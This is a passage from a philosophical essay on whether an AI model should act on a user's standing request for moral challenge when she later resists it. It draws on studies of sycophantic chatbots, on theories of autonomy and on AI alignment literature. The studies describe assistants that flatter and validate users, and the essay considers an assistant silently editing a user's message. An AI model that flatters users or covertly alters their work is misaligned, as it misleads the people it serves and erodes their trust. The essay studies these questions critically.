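People who had the sycophantic assistant felt more understood than people who had the challenging one. They also found the conversations more helpful, felt better after them and were more inclined to act on the advice. These differences don't seem to have disappeared with practice. Of these measures, only feeling understood rose over the three weeks, and the researchers report that rise for the sycophantic and neutral groups. Other measures, including how people felt after a conversation, stayed flat or fell slightly.

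But the challenges didn't drive people away. About 16% of those with an assistant failed to complete all twelve sessions, and this rate didn't differ significantly between the conditions. People's emotional well-being was also no better with the sycophantic assistant than with the other two. The participants were promised a $10 bonus for finishing, so their staying shows that they could put up with the challenges, but not that they would have chosen them without pay.

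We can learn only so much about Nadia from these experiments, for two reasons. First, the participants hadn't asked to be challenged. Nadia had, which might make the question about Owen easier to take, because she would know why the assistant was asking it. But the question might also be harder to take, because it would remind her of a resolution she was breaking. Second, many of the assistants challenged people more or less constantly. Nadia asked for a remark when she made excuses, and a person could want that but hate an assistant that found fault with everything. Models newer than GPT-4o may also be better at recognizing when a challenge is worth making.

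### What people value afterwards

*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart (2026) in which 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular chatbot with its ordinary settings. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed it more and were keener to use it again, but those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one.

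The two kinds of question ranked the chatbots in opposite orders. But each participant talked to only one chatbot, so nobody reported learning more from one while preferring the other. Hall and Hart measured how much people felt they had learned but, as Lee points out, not whether they made better decisions. Participants' longer replies are also ambiguous, because people who feel attacked may write a lot to defend themselves.

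Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, had 31 people each discuss three hypothetical dilemmas with GPT-4o, which used a different style for each dilemma. The participants were all in a Korean setting and already used to AI. In one dilemma, a friend has confessed to a hit-and-run and an innocent man is about to stand trial for it. In another, a friend's fiancé is having an affair. In the third, helping a homeless sibling would use up the money for a wedding.

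The "active" style praised the participant's choice and criticised the alternative. The "passive" style avoided judgment and stressed that the decision was the participant's. The "neutral" style set out the gains and losses on both sides and encouraged participants to reconsider, so it was a mild moral challenge despite its name.

| Style of reply | Felt actively supportive (1–7) | Seemed objective (1–7) | Rise in confidence (points out of 100) | Openness on the "dogmatism" items (1–7, higher is more open) |
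|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 6.42 | 3.45 | 9.0 | 4.09 |
| Passive | 5.07 | 3.94 | 8.4 | 4.29 |
| Neutral | 3.87 | 4.71 | 4.7 | 5.18 |

People changed their decision in only 3.2% of sessions. All three conversation styles made them more confident in their views, but the neutral style raised confidence about half as much as the other two and produced the highest scores for open-minded thinking.

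Those scores need some caution because the scale measured, to some extent, what the assistant did as well as how the person thought. Participants rated statements about the conversation they had just had, including whether they were able to learn from challenging questions. An assistant that asks no challenging questions will score badly on that item whatever state of mind it leaves people in.

The interviews reveal more about the wish for challenge. One participant complained that the neutral assistant "kept opposing" and that this hadn't felt good. Others said the assistant had made their position more sophisticated or more concrete, and one compared it to a real friend, who can tell you when you aren't convincing. Ryu and colleagues conclude that people found the neutral style uncomfortable at first but valuable in the end. This is what we would expect if people dislike being challenged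 and later endorse it.

The published quotations support it only loosely. The participant who described the discomfort is not among those quoted on the benefits, so the quotations don't show any one person moving from annoyance to approval. The interviews also took place in the same session, so participants were looking back after half an hour with a researcher in the room, which is different from looking back after a month. And because the dilemmas were invented, nobody was challenged about something they had actually done, such as letting a colleague take the blame.

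Most participants found the passive style insincere, though many people would regard it as the respectful option. One complained that the assistant just told them the choice was up to them. A few took its restraint as approval, as Nadia might if her draft came without comment.

Ryu and colleagues also found that people's preferences depended on how close they were to a decision. Those who were still unsure valued the neutral assistant's questions, while those who had already made up their minds wanted reassurance. One said that hearing some "rationalization logic" would make their mind feel lighter. Nadia fits this pattern. She gave her instruction when she had no particular excuse to defend, but by the time she typed "just write it" she had decided what to send. A standing instruction about excuses tends to take effect just when the user who gave it would rather be comforted.

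### Benefit is not proof of a wish

Several studies suggest that being challenged, or at least not being flattered, has good effects. Cheng and colleagues asked people to write to the other person in an imagined dilemma. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, people with the sycophantic assistant became slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

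In another of their studies, with 592 people, a single sycophantic chat left users feeling that they had talked about their problem enough. They also expected that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them. Those are the people who might otherwise have challenged them morally, so this could matter even if the assistant never offers any moral challenge.

Other results are less encouraging. Naveed and Fain had another 198 people write two emails of complaint and revise them with feedback from one of the four versions of the assistant. People who worked with the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 9 for the baseline, but the finished emails were no better. In the policy discussions, people lost confidence in their opinion 13.9% of the time with the objective version and 3.6% of the time with the baseline. Whether that helped them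 depends on whether they had been overconfident to begin with, which Naveed and Fain had no way of knowing.

People can also change their behaviour after a confrontation they disliked. In *Standing Up for a Change*, Czopp, Monteith and Mark (2006) led participants to make stereotyped inferences about Black people and then confronted them. The participants felt bad about themselves. They also thought badly of the person who confronted them, especially when the confrontation was hostile, but they gave fewer stereotyped answers afterwards.

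None of this shows that the people involved had wanted to be challenged. An apology benefits the person who receives it, and less stereotyping benefits the people who would have been stereotyped. These benefits, like the harm to Owen, are good reasons for an assistant to speak up, but they would apply equally to someone who had never wanted to be questioned and never came to accept it. People can also want a challenge that brings no benefit, as Tomas does when he wants his assistant to question him about eating meat but goes on eating it.

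### The same people at all three points

None of these studies asked the same people all three of what they wanted beforehand, how they felt during the challenge and what they thought of it later. Dorison and colleagues compared predictions with experience, and Ryu and colleagues compared reactions to a conversation with judgments shortly after it. Ibrahim and colleagues measured what people wanted in advance and what they chose, but in separate groups.

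Separate groups can't show how many people are in Nadia's position. Let w be the share of people who wish for challenge beforehand, and c the share who choose it during a conversation. The share who wish for it and then don't choose it must lie between

max(0, w − c) and min(w, 1 − c).

Suppose half of all people would wish for moral challenge if asked on a quiet afternoon, and a quarter would choose it during a conversation. If everyone who chose it had also wished for it, 25% of people would share Nadia's conflict of wishing for challenge but not choosing it. If no one who chose it had wished for it, 50% would share her conflict. The two surveys would produce the same results in both cases. If half of people wished for challenge and half chose it, the conflict could affect no one, or everyone who had the wish.

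A better study would first ask people, some weeks ahead, whether they wanted an assistant to question their conduct and on which subjects. It would then give some of them a challenging assistant and others an ordinary one, regardless of their answers. It would record their reactions at the time, then ask a day later and again a month later whether they were glad of the questions and wanted them to continue. The people who had said no would be as important as those who had said yes. If both groups were equally glad, the experience might have changed their minds, and their approval would then be poor evidence of what they had wanted before.

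## Why should the reflective wish count for more than the present dislike?

Even if researchers ran that study and found that most people share Nadia's conflict, they wouldn't have shown which side an assistant should take. The usual argument for favoring the reflective wish is that it expresses the person's own view, while annoyance is only something that happens to them.

In a passage that the philosopher Scanlon quotes, Frankfurt defends this idea by comparing the mind with the body. A person's body can move without the person doing anything, as in a spasm. Frankfurt thinks a passion can likewise occur in a person's mind while the person remains passive, so we shouldn't identify people with everything that goes on in their minds. The unwilling addict, for example, is passive towards the craving he has sided against.

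If Nadia's instruction expressed a second-order volition, she has sided with her desire to be honest against her desire to escape blame. Frankfurt (2005) describes how much effort people put into working out what they are really like and whether they can change it. Her instruction is a small product of that effort, which an assistant would waste if it ignored the instruction whenever she was annoyed.

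However, this argument favours honesty over escaping blame, whereas Nadia's present dislike is of being questioned. She could side completely with honesty and still find the question about Owen humiliating. Her wish for challenge is also, strictly speaking, a first-order desire, so any special authority it has must come from the volition behind it.

Nadia's request for the message isn't much like a spasm, either, because "Just write it" expresses a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains that only the agent can initiate her actions, so she has to treat her own judgment about what to do as authoritative whenever she acts. Anyone who thinks Nadia's earlier instruction represents her has to explain why her later decision doesn't.

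### A second-order desire is still a desire

In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson objected to Frankfurt's essay by asking whether someone could be a wanton about her second-order desires, not caring which of them prevails.

On Frankfurt's account, Nadia sides with honesty over escaping blame if her highest-order volition favours honesty. Suppose she has a second-order volition that honesty move her, but only a first-order desire to escape blame. The second-order volition is itself a desire, and Watson sees no reason why she must care whether it wins. It adds another desire to the conflict without giving any of them special status. If we reply that a third-order volition supports it, we can ask the same question about that one, and so on without end.

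The objection matters in practice because second-order desires can conflict. Nadia might want to be motivated by honesty and also want to be less troubled by guilt. Both desires are second-order, so an assistant can't decide which one to support by comparing their levels.

### Frankfurt's replies

Frankfurt had foreseen the regress. He wrote that only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" keep people from forming desires of ever higher orders, but he thought a decisive commitment could end the series without being arbitrary. Suppose the man wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate. If a friend asks whether he approves of wanting this, he can answer that the question doesn't arise, because his commitment has settled it at every level.

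Watson finds this arbitrary if it only means that the man refuses to go any higher. And if commitment is what counts, the levels are unnecessary, because people can commit directly to a course of action. Decisiveness is also a poor way to choose between Nadia's wishes, because she may have typed "just write it" more decisively than she typed her instruction.

Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, lists the ideas Frankfurt added to deal with the regress, including wholeheartedness and satisfaction, and questions whether they succeed. A wholehearted person may still have conflicting desires, but she is fully on one side of the conflict. Nadia could dread the director's reaction and still be wholehearted about treating Owen fairly. But we still need to know what being fully on one side consists of, and if it is another desire, the regress starts again.

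Frankfurt stops the regress of higher-order desires by appealing to satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describe as an absence of "restlessness or resistance" towards the motives that move a person. An absence isn't a desire, so it doesn't need a higher desire to support it. But people can also stop resisting because they have given up. Someone too worn out to object to anything would count as satisfied with whatever moved her.

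Whether Nadia's irritation is the restlessness Frankfurt has in mind depends on what she is resisting. If she resists being moved by fairness at all, she isn't satisfied with that motive. But she may be satisfied with it and only resist being reminded of it by software.

*The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* defends Frankfurt against critics who complain that his account lacks moral foundations. These critics often miss his aim, which was to describe how people avoid being passive about what they care about. According to a review of his book *The Reasons of Love* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Frankfurt came to explain caring as a commitment to one's own desires. We want some of our desires to last, but we are indifferent to whether other desires last, or want them to end.

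This suggests a more useful test, which is how the user would feel if each desire faded. Nadia would probably be alarmed to lose her desire to treat Owen fairly, but relieved to lose her dislike of questions. That difference seems a better reason for favouring her instruction than the fact that it comes from a higher-order desire. But the test can also favour the dislike, since another user might value her resistance to being questioned as a mark of independence and be sorry to lose it. Caring about something also doesn't guarantee that it is wise to do so, since Frankfurt thinks something can matter to a person without any reason in its favour.

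### What else might speak for Nadia

Watson instead bases his account on judgment. He distinguishes valuing something from desiring it. His example is a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees nothing good in doing so, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh. For Watson, people's values are roughly the aims and principles that they would say, when calm and not deceiving themselves, make for a good and defensible life. They act freely to the extent that these values determine what they do.

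Watson points out that people usually start by asking which course of action is most worth taking, rather than which of their desires should win. This fits Nadia's instruction rather well. She probably thought that managers should own up to their mistakes, and didn't consider which of her desires should win. On Watson's account, her instruction can have authority because it expresses that value, even if the desire behind it is only first-order.

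Watson also describes desires that influence a person's judgment while they last. With the director waiting, Nadia may sincerely believe that Owen won't mind. If she thought otherwise yesterday and will think otherwise tomorrow, today's belief is weak evidence of her values. Her discomfort at the question gives her a reason to relieve it, but, as Watson notes about desires in general, there is usually more than one way to do that. She could relieve it just as well by correcting the director's assumption as by silencing the assistant.

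The philosopher Michael Bratman gives more importance to plans and policies. As Killmister explains in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Bratman thinks a person endorses a desire by adopting a policy of treating it, or what it is for, as a justification when she decides what to do. Nadia's standing instruction is either such a policy or a way of enforcing one. It covers many occasions and ties what she does this week to what she resolved months ago. A single impatient request doesn't do that, although a later policy against being questioned would, and it would conflict with her earlier one.

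Killmister uses the case of Sally to illustrate a restriction Bratman adds to Frankfurt's original account. Sally is afraid of flying, so she drives to her holiday even though she knows planes are safer than cars. She wants to act on her fear, so on Frankfurt's account she acts freely. Bratman thinks a person doesn't properly endorse a desire if they act on it only to get relief from it. If Nadia tells the assistant to be quiet only to stop feeling uncomfortable, her dislike of the question has no more authority than Sally's fear.

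But Sally might regard the fear as part of who she is and think she would be untrue to herself if she ignored it. Nadia could likewise say that she is just someone who hates being told. Bratman's condition would then allow the dislike to count. Killmister therefore separates two kinds of endorsement. People can treat an attitude as a reason for action while thinking it unreasonable, which makes them self-governing in one respect and less so in another. Nadia might be in that position if she lets her dislike decide what the assistant does but wouldn't defend the dislike.

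John Christman adds a condition about a desire's history. A desire passes his test only if the person wouldn't reject it after reflecting on how she came to have it. Suppose Nadia hates being questioned because her father cross-examined her at dinner every night. When she realises this, she might disown the dislike, or she might decide that her father had taught her to recognise bullying. Her instruction to the assistant to challenge her needs the same scrutiny. She may have given it after her own painful mistake, or because a previous boss convinced her that any explanation is an excuse, or even because an assistant planted the wish.

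Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, deny that any single part of the mind has this authority. They ask how well the beliefs and desires behind an action are integrated into the person's whole personality. Beliefs and desires are better integrated the deeper they are and the less they conflict with other deep attitudes. Appetites and feelings can be as well integrated as considered judgments. If Nadia tries to be fair to her children, her friends and the rest of her team, an instruction that supports fairness expresses much more of her than a bad mood does. But if she gave the instruction on a whim and has always preferred to work things out alone, her dislike may express more of her.

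Whittingham, in *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy*, also argues against putting one part of the self in charge, partly because this doesn't explain how that part exerts authority over the rest. In Whittingham's alternative, people are more self-governing the richer and broader their view of a decision is. A question about Owen could then make Nadia more self-governing by bringing him back into her view of the decision, even if she had never asked for such questions. This supports moral challenge in general, but it gives her instruction no special role.

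### When the considered judgment is worse

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), a white boy named Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner, and he resolves to turn Jim in. When he gets the chance, he can't do it, and he accuses himself of weakness.

In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly uses Huck as an example of inverse akrasia, which is doing the right thing while mistakenly believing one should do otherwise. In Arpaly's reading, Huck's time with Jim has taught him to see Jim as a person like himself, although he never consciously concludes this. His reluctance to turn Jim in responds to a good moral reason, and he deserves praise for acting on it.

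If Huck had asked a friend to challenge him whenever his resolve to turn Jim in weakened, he would have meant it, and he might well have wanted his sense of duty to move him instead of his affection for Jim. A friend who put that wish ahead of Huck's present reluctance would have helped send Jim back into slavery. If a reflective wish counts just because it is reflective, Huck's counts as much as Nadia's.

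Not everyone accepts this reading of the novel. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that the book, especially its final part, doesn't support the lessons that Arpaly and others draw from it. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, argues that Huck isn't acting against his better judgment, because by then he has none. For a reading tour in 1895, Twain added a line in which Huck says he can't tell whether he is doing right or wrong. Holton thinks that Huck already recognises, though confusedly, that his loyalty to Jim has moral weight.

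If Holton is right, Huck's hesitation was a sign of moral doubt, and a good friend would have asked him about it instead of strengthening his resolve. Nadia's reluctance to be questioned could also come partly from moral doubt. She may sense that correcting the record would expose Owen to questions about another mistake, which the director hasn't noticed. An assistant that treated her reluctance only as an obstacle would miss that doubt.

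Arpaly's argument doesn't depend on Huck, because she also describes a student who waves a copy of *Atlas Shrugged*, Ayn Rand's novel in praise of self-interest, and preaches selfishness, but loses sleep helping classmates. Suppose he has told his assistant to object whenever he gives his time away for nothing, and one evening he asks it to help him prepare notes for a classmate who is failing. If the assistant follows his instruction, it will question his generosity, which is one of the best things about him.

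In *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, Rudy-Hiller considers someone like Leo who finds the willpower to follow his principles and scornfully refuses to help a charity. Rudy-Hiller thinks he would be to blame even though the refusal didn't express what he truly cares about. Likewise, if Nadia lets Owen take the blame, acting out of character won't excuse her. Finding out what a person truly cares about therefore doesn't settle what they ought to do.

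Rudy-Hiller also distinguishes accepting a norm from being in its grip. People accept a norm if it moves them because it fits what they care about, and are in its grip if it moves them only through habit or social pressure. Someone who has kept a kosher diet since childhood may suddenly realise that its rules mean nothing to her. Leo may be in the grip of Rand's ideas, and Nadia of a management slogan about excuses. Either could sincerely ask for challenges that support a norm they don't care about.

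### Scrupulosity and self-contempt

Ruth, another hypothetical user, asks her assistant to check every message she sends for selfish motives. She has scrupulosity, an anxious preoccupation with having done wrong that reassurance relieves only briefly. She worries that she was unkind if she declines an invitation, and that she only wanted to be liked if she accepts.

Holton's account of conscience helps to explain what is wrong with Ruth's request. He thinks Twain saw conscience as a monitor that checks behaviour against whatever moral codes a person has absorbed, including bad or inconsistent ones. Huck complains that his conscience would have kept him awake whether or not he gave Jim up. Ruth's conscience also objects to whatever she does, so its objections can't help her choose. If the assistant objects too, it will give her more to worry about without helping her decide.

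Ruth could easily pass Frankfurt's original test, because she may want her guilt to move her, want to want that, and so on at every higher level. Watson has a better answer, because he thinks upbringing can leave people with aversions that sound like moral judgments but don't reflect their values. His example is someone who learned to think that divorce is always wrong and still shrinks from it after they no longer see any justification for staying married. If Ruth would say in a calm moment that nobody needs to examine every message, her wish for challenge doesn't express her values.

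Other people ask for harsh treatment because they think they deserve it. Killmister describes people who knowingly sabotage their careers or relationships and take their desire for self-sabotage as their reason. A user like this might tell an assistant to be merciless about his failings and accept every insult as confirmation. Killmister also reports that Bratman and the philosopher David Velleman raised depression as a problem for Frankfurt, because depression can produce a second-order volition in someone who doesn't identify with the desire in the right way. Some philosophers go further and argue that a point of view isn't truly a person's own if it lacks respect for that person.

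Not every severe request comes from self-contempt. A man who has lied to his wife may be right to want blunt questions about it. His wish differs from self-contempt partly because he can satisfy it by behaving better. Once he stops lying, or Nadia stops making excuses, the questions are no longer needed. Someone who wants to hear that he is worthless can't satisfy the wish that way, and the assistant has good reason to give it little weight and respond to the distress behind it.

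### If neither desire has her full backing

Nadia may side with neither the wish nor the dislike. Frankfurt warned in 1971 that a severe conflict among second-order desires can paralyse people, or leave them watching helplessly as something moves them to act. He later treated ambivalence as a disease of the will and wholeheartedness as the will's healthy state. A challenge might then help Nadia simply by getting her to make up her mind.

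Several philosophers doubt that ambivalence is a defect. Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* argues from cases in which it contributes to well-being. Brunning's *Integration, Ambivalence, and Mental Conflict* (2015) criticises the broader ideal of a mind without conflict. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* argues that treating a harmonious self as the model of health has a substantial drawback.

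Their view is more plausible if we suppose that the director has dismissed people for smaller errors and that Nadia has two children to support. She is then torn because both Owen and her children have a real claim on her. If she stopped feeling torn, it would probably be because she was no longer paying attention to Owen or to her children.

If she is divided in this way, an assistant can't justify either a challenge or silence by saying that the real Nadia wants it. It has to decide on other grounds, such as the harm to Owen and how much the question would burden her. A single question is a small burden and leaves the decision with her. The assistant could also acknowledge both concerns, for example by asking whether there is a way to be fair to Owen that she could afford. If it pressed her repeatedly about Owen, it would be treating her worry about her children as a weakness to overcome.

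### Where the accounts agree and disagree

Most of these philosophers would give more weight to a wish that lasts. Watson looks for long-term aims, Bratman for policies, and Frankfurt for desires people are committed to keeping. Arpaly illustrates a wish that doesn't last with Flaubert's Madame Bovary, who throws herself into charity after a love affair ends and loses interest when the next lover arrives. A user who asks for moral challenge after a stirring podcast may be in a similarly passing mood.

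The wish also counts for more if it is well informed. If no assistant had ever questioned Nadia when she gave her instruction, she was partly guessing about what she was asking for. She may also need to know where the wish came from, as Christman's condition suggests. And the wish counts for more if it fits the rest of what she cares about, which is the main concern of Arpaly and Schroeder's account.

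A present dislike can be just as stable, informed and well integrated as a second-order wish, so the wish doesn't deserve priority just because it is second-order or came before the conversation. Someone may have disliked moral commentary for years, know exactly what it is like, and value working things out alone. If she once asked for challenge on an impulse, her dislike should count for more. Nadia's instruction deserves priority only if it is more stable, informed and well integrated than her irritation, and on the natural reading of her case it is.

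The accounts disagree more about Leo and Ruth.

| Account | Leo's wish to be challenged for being generous | Ruth's wish to be challenged about every message |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt in 1971 | Has authority if he wants selfish desires to move him | Has authority if she wants her guilt to move her |
| Frankfurt on satisfaction | Doubtful if he is uneasy about acting selfishly | Doubtful, because she is rarely at ease with any motive |
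| Watson | Has authority if he would defend selfishness in a cool moment | Lacks authority if it comes from anxiety and not from judgment |
| Bratman | Has authority if he has a policy of reasoning this way | Lacks authority if she only wants relief from guilt |
| Christman | Depends on whether he would reject how he acquired it | Depends on whether she would reject how she acquired it |
| Arpaly and Schroeder | Has little authority, because his generosity runs deeper | Depends on how much it conflicts with her other deep concerns |

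Part of the disagreement about Leo is over whether a wish must be good to count as his own. On strictly internal accounts like Frankfurt's, neither the origin nor the content of a higher-order attitude matters, so a foolish wish can be fully a person's own. Philosophers such as Susan Wolf think people govern themselves only if they can recognise and respond to good reasons. If Leo reflects and can't see any reason to help a failing classmate, they would doubt that his reflection has authority over his kindness.

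None of these accounts settles what an assistant should do, because they are mainly meant to explain when an action or a desire is a person's own. Someone could accept that Leo's wish is fully his own and still think a decent friend would ignore it. And even if Nadia's irritation isn't truly her own, it doesn't follow that software should decide which of her desires to support.

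## Does acting on the wish make a moral challenge a service to the user?

Suppose Nadia's instruction deserves priority over her irritation. An assistant that asks about Owen is then acting on the wish that better represents her, but it may still not be doing her a service. People can be right about what a friend wants on reflection and still be a nuisance when they act on it.

The argument that the challenge is a service has three premises and a conclusion:

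1. The user has a wish for challenge that covers the present occasion.
2. That wish has authority over the user's present preference.
3. Serving someone means acting on their authoritative wishes.
4. So an assistant that offers a fitting challenge serves the user.

A challenge is fitting if it deals with the kind of conduct the user had in mind, gets the facts right, and is no harsher or longer than the wish calls for. Asking Nadia "Is that fair to him?" fits her instruction, but withholding the draft until she confesses would not.

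The argument depends most on its premise about service. Someone could accept everything it assumes about Nadia's mind and still think that assistants serve people by doing what they ask at the time. A barman who pours a regular a third whisky has served him, even if the man said last week that he was cutting down.

The premise is too strong as a definition. The barman is one counterexample, and another is a paramedic who serves an unconscious stranger by treating him, without knowing any of his wishes. But the argument needs only the weaker claim that acting on someone's authoritative wish is one way to serve them. The draft and the question can then both be services to Nadia, and the assistant can provide both.

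In the weaker sense, a moral challenge is a service if it supports what the user wants on reflection, but it may not benefit them or be right. Leo's wish for objections to his generosity might be fully his own, for example, and an assistant that acted on it would help him become the person he wants to be without doing him any good.

### Which of Nadia's wants should the assistant follow?

AI researchers face a similar problem when they try to define an AI that does what its user wants. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He later called this property "intent alignment" in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). An AI can have this property even if it fails to do what its operator wants. If an assistant buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, but she prefers oranges, Christiano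 still counts it as aligned.

An assistant that questioned Nadia because it had honestly misread her instruction would therefore be aligned, but it wouldn't have served her, since serving her depends on what she really wants.

Christiano also thinks an aligned AI should decide whether to ask about apples and oranges by considering how much the choice matters to the operator, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be. He is discussing questions that clarify what someone wants, but the same approach seems reasonable for moral questions. Nadia's annoyance would then count against asking about Owen without ruling it out.

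The definition doesn't settle which of Nadia's wants the assistant should act on. Christiano admits that "what H wants", where H is the operator, is even more problematic than "trying", and he considers clarifying it part of the alignment problem. An assistant that asks about Owen and one that silently writes the message could both be trying to do what Nadia wants.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six targets that an AI could align with. They lead to different verdicts on Nadia.

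| Target | What the assistant follows | Should it ask Nadia about Owen? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Yes by her standing instruction, apparently no by "just write it" |
| Expressed intentions | What she means by her words | Yes, if she only meant to skip the preamble |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | No, if she usually cuts such questions short |
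| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Probably, but more information could also make her bolder |
| Interests or well-being | What is objectively best for her | Unclear, because honesty could cost her the job |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or society defines it | Yes by either standard |

Revealed preferences give the clearest case against asking. Gabriel doubts that they have much authority, partly because people adapt their preferences to their circumstances. He quotes Sen on people with so little hope in life that they are reconciled to deprivation. In a much milder way, someone who has only used agreeable assistants may have stopped expecting anything else. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for alignment.

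Informed preferences come closest to the wish for challenge, but they are preferences Nadia would have under better conditions. She already has her wish, and may have formed it with little idea of what it involved. Gabriel, following Hume, also points out that a person can be fully informed and good at choosing means while having any aim, including a harmful one. If Nadia learned that the director would never check who approved the list, she might want the misleading message even more.

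Gabriel's discussion of interests suggests reasons on both sides, because he counts security, social relationships and a sense of self-worth as parts of well-being. If Nadia lets Owen take the blame, she might keep her job but lose his trust or some of her self-respect.

If the target is values, it matters whose values they are. Leaving Owen with the blame is probably wrong by both Nadia's standards and society's. The two may differ on the note to her running group. Many people would consider it a white lie, but it is the sort of excuse Nadia asked the assistant to point out.

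*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) finds Gabriel's definition of values too vague to put into practice, and instead defines values as criteria that people use in making choices and that are not merely instrumental. Fairness to staff is one of Nadia's values in this sense if she uses it to decide what to do, and not only to avoid losing good employees. This definition is more practical because she can be more specific about her past choices than about what she values in general.

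*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reports that researchers often use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. In Nadia's case, the choice of term can change whether a moral challenge counts as a service. The service argument works best if the assistant follows her own values, and it fails if the assistant follows only her revealed preferences. Gabriel favours moral principles that combine several of the targets, such as leaving people free to direct the AI within limits that protect others.

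London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, instead think AI should help people advance their life plans and well-being while upholding their rights. On that view, Nadia's instruction matters if becoming an honest manager is part of the life she is trying to lead. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that AI systems follow standards that suit their social roles and that everyone with a stake should negotiate, presumably including people in Owen's position. If those people and the users agreed that a good assistant asks one question before helping someone shift blame, the assistant would have a reason to ask even if Nadia had never wanted it to.

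### Asking for help with one's own will

Philosophers of religion have considered a much stronger kind of help. In *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will*, Stump (1988) asks how God could make people morally better without turning them into puppets. She imagines a Christian, Patricius, who believes it is wrong to beat his wife, Monica, but beats her when he is in a rage. Afterwards, when he is calm, he prays for God to change his will.

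Stump argues that if God answers by making Patricius's desire not to beat her prevail, God gives him freedom of will rather than taking it away. Patricius already had a second-order desire for this change, but his rages kept defeating it. Without that desire, the same intervention would undermine his freedom. The resulting goodness is also partly his own, because it began with his request.

Stump's argument depends on a revision of Frankfurt's theory. She thinks people form second-order desires by reasoning about which of their first-order desires are good to pursue, even if they reason hastily or badly. A second-order desire therefore expresses what the person accepts, and a first-order desire that defeats it is an internal obstacle. Her example is a lecturer who wants to leave a room to teach a class. The door is unlocked, but a black cat is asleep above it, and his superstitious fear keeps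 him inside. A colleague who persuaded him to walk past the cat, at his request, would be helping him do what he had already decided was best.

The assistant would be more like this colleague than like God, because it can't directly strengthen Nadia's desire to be fair and can only mention Owen and leave her to respond. If directly strengthening someone's desire respects their freedom when they ask for it, asking them a question should too. The timing is also similar, because Patricius prays between rages and Nadia gave her instruction when she had no excuse to defend.

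Nadia's case differs from Patricius's in two important ways. An assistant has to interpret what she typed, while God presumably knows exactly what Patricius wants. She also asked only for a remark, not for a change in her will as Patricius does. An assistant that tried to make her fairer by playing on her fear of the director would give her a kind of help she hadn't requested.

Stump's discussion of Augustine shows why the terms of a request matter. When Augustine prayed for sexual continence, he silently added "But not yet". Stump argues that God would have gone against Augustine's own second-order desire by making him continent immediately. "Just write it" might contain a similar reservation, such as "not before my meeting". The assistant could respect that by supplying the draft first and keeping the question to one line. If it held the question until after the meeting, Nadia might already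 have sent the message.

Stump also considers Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. After watching newsreel footage of the devastation in Poland, he urged his heart in his diary to "be hard". She argues that if God had hardened it, God would not have violated his freedom, because Goebbels would have got the will he wanted. Her argument therefore shows at most that helping people have the will they want respects their freedom, not that it is good to help them. There can be overwhelming reasons not to.

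### The charge of paternalism

Critics may object that challenging Nadia when she wants to be left alone is paternalistic. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism by three conditions: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without their consent, and acts only because it believes this will improve their welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

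The question about Owen barely interferes with Nadia's liberty, because she has the draft and can send it without answering. An assistant that withheld the draft, or added the sentence "I approved the list" without telling her, would interfere much more.

Nadia also consented to such questions when she gave her instruction. According to *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024), valid consent usually requires that a person has the capacity to decide, decides voluntarily and knows the relevant facts. Nothing suggests that Nadia lacked capacity or was pressured, but she may not have known enough about how the questions would feel. Manzini and colleagues also doubt that agreeing to terms at the outset can cover everything a general-purpose assistant might later do. Whether "just write it" cancels her consent is a separate question.

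If the assistant asks because Nadia requested it, or partly for Owen's sake, it also isn't acting only on a belief about what is good for her. Dworkin's definition requires all three conditions, so a brief question that she asked for isn't paternalistic, even if she no longer feels like hearing it. Acting on an unspoken wish would be harder to defend against the charge of paternalism, because the assistant couldn't point to her consent.

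Dworkin's definition may not cover everything people resent about paternalism. Nadia could feel that software was treating her like a child even if it left all her options open. *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (Callard, 2017) describes a "parental model" of teaching, in which teachers know better than their pupils what should happen to the pupils. Callard thinks this suits young children but is disrespectful to college students. The assistant can avoid a parental tone by referring to Nadia's own request: "You asked me to point out excuses, and I think this may be one." That way, it doesn't claim to know better than she does how she should live.

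### Wanting values one can't yet see clearly

Nadia's instruction is easiest to understand if she already values honesty and wants to live up to it. Callard calls changing yourself to live up to a value you already hold self-cultivation. On a visit to relatives in Hungary, Callard gave up vegetarianism because she felt that refusing their food made her a bad guest. She already valued hospitality, so she could see in advance what the change was for.

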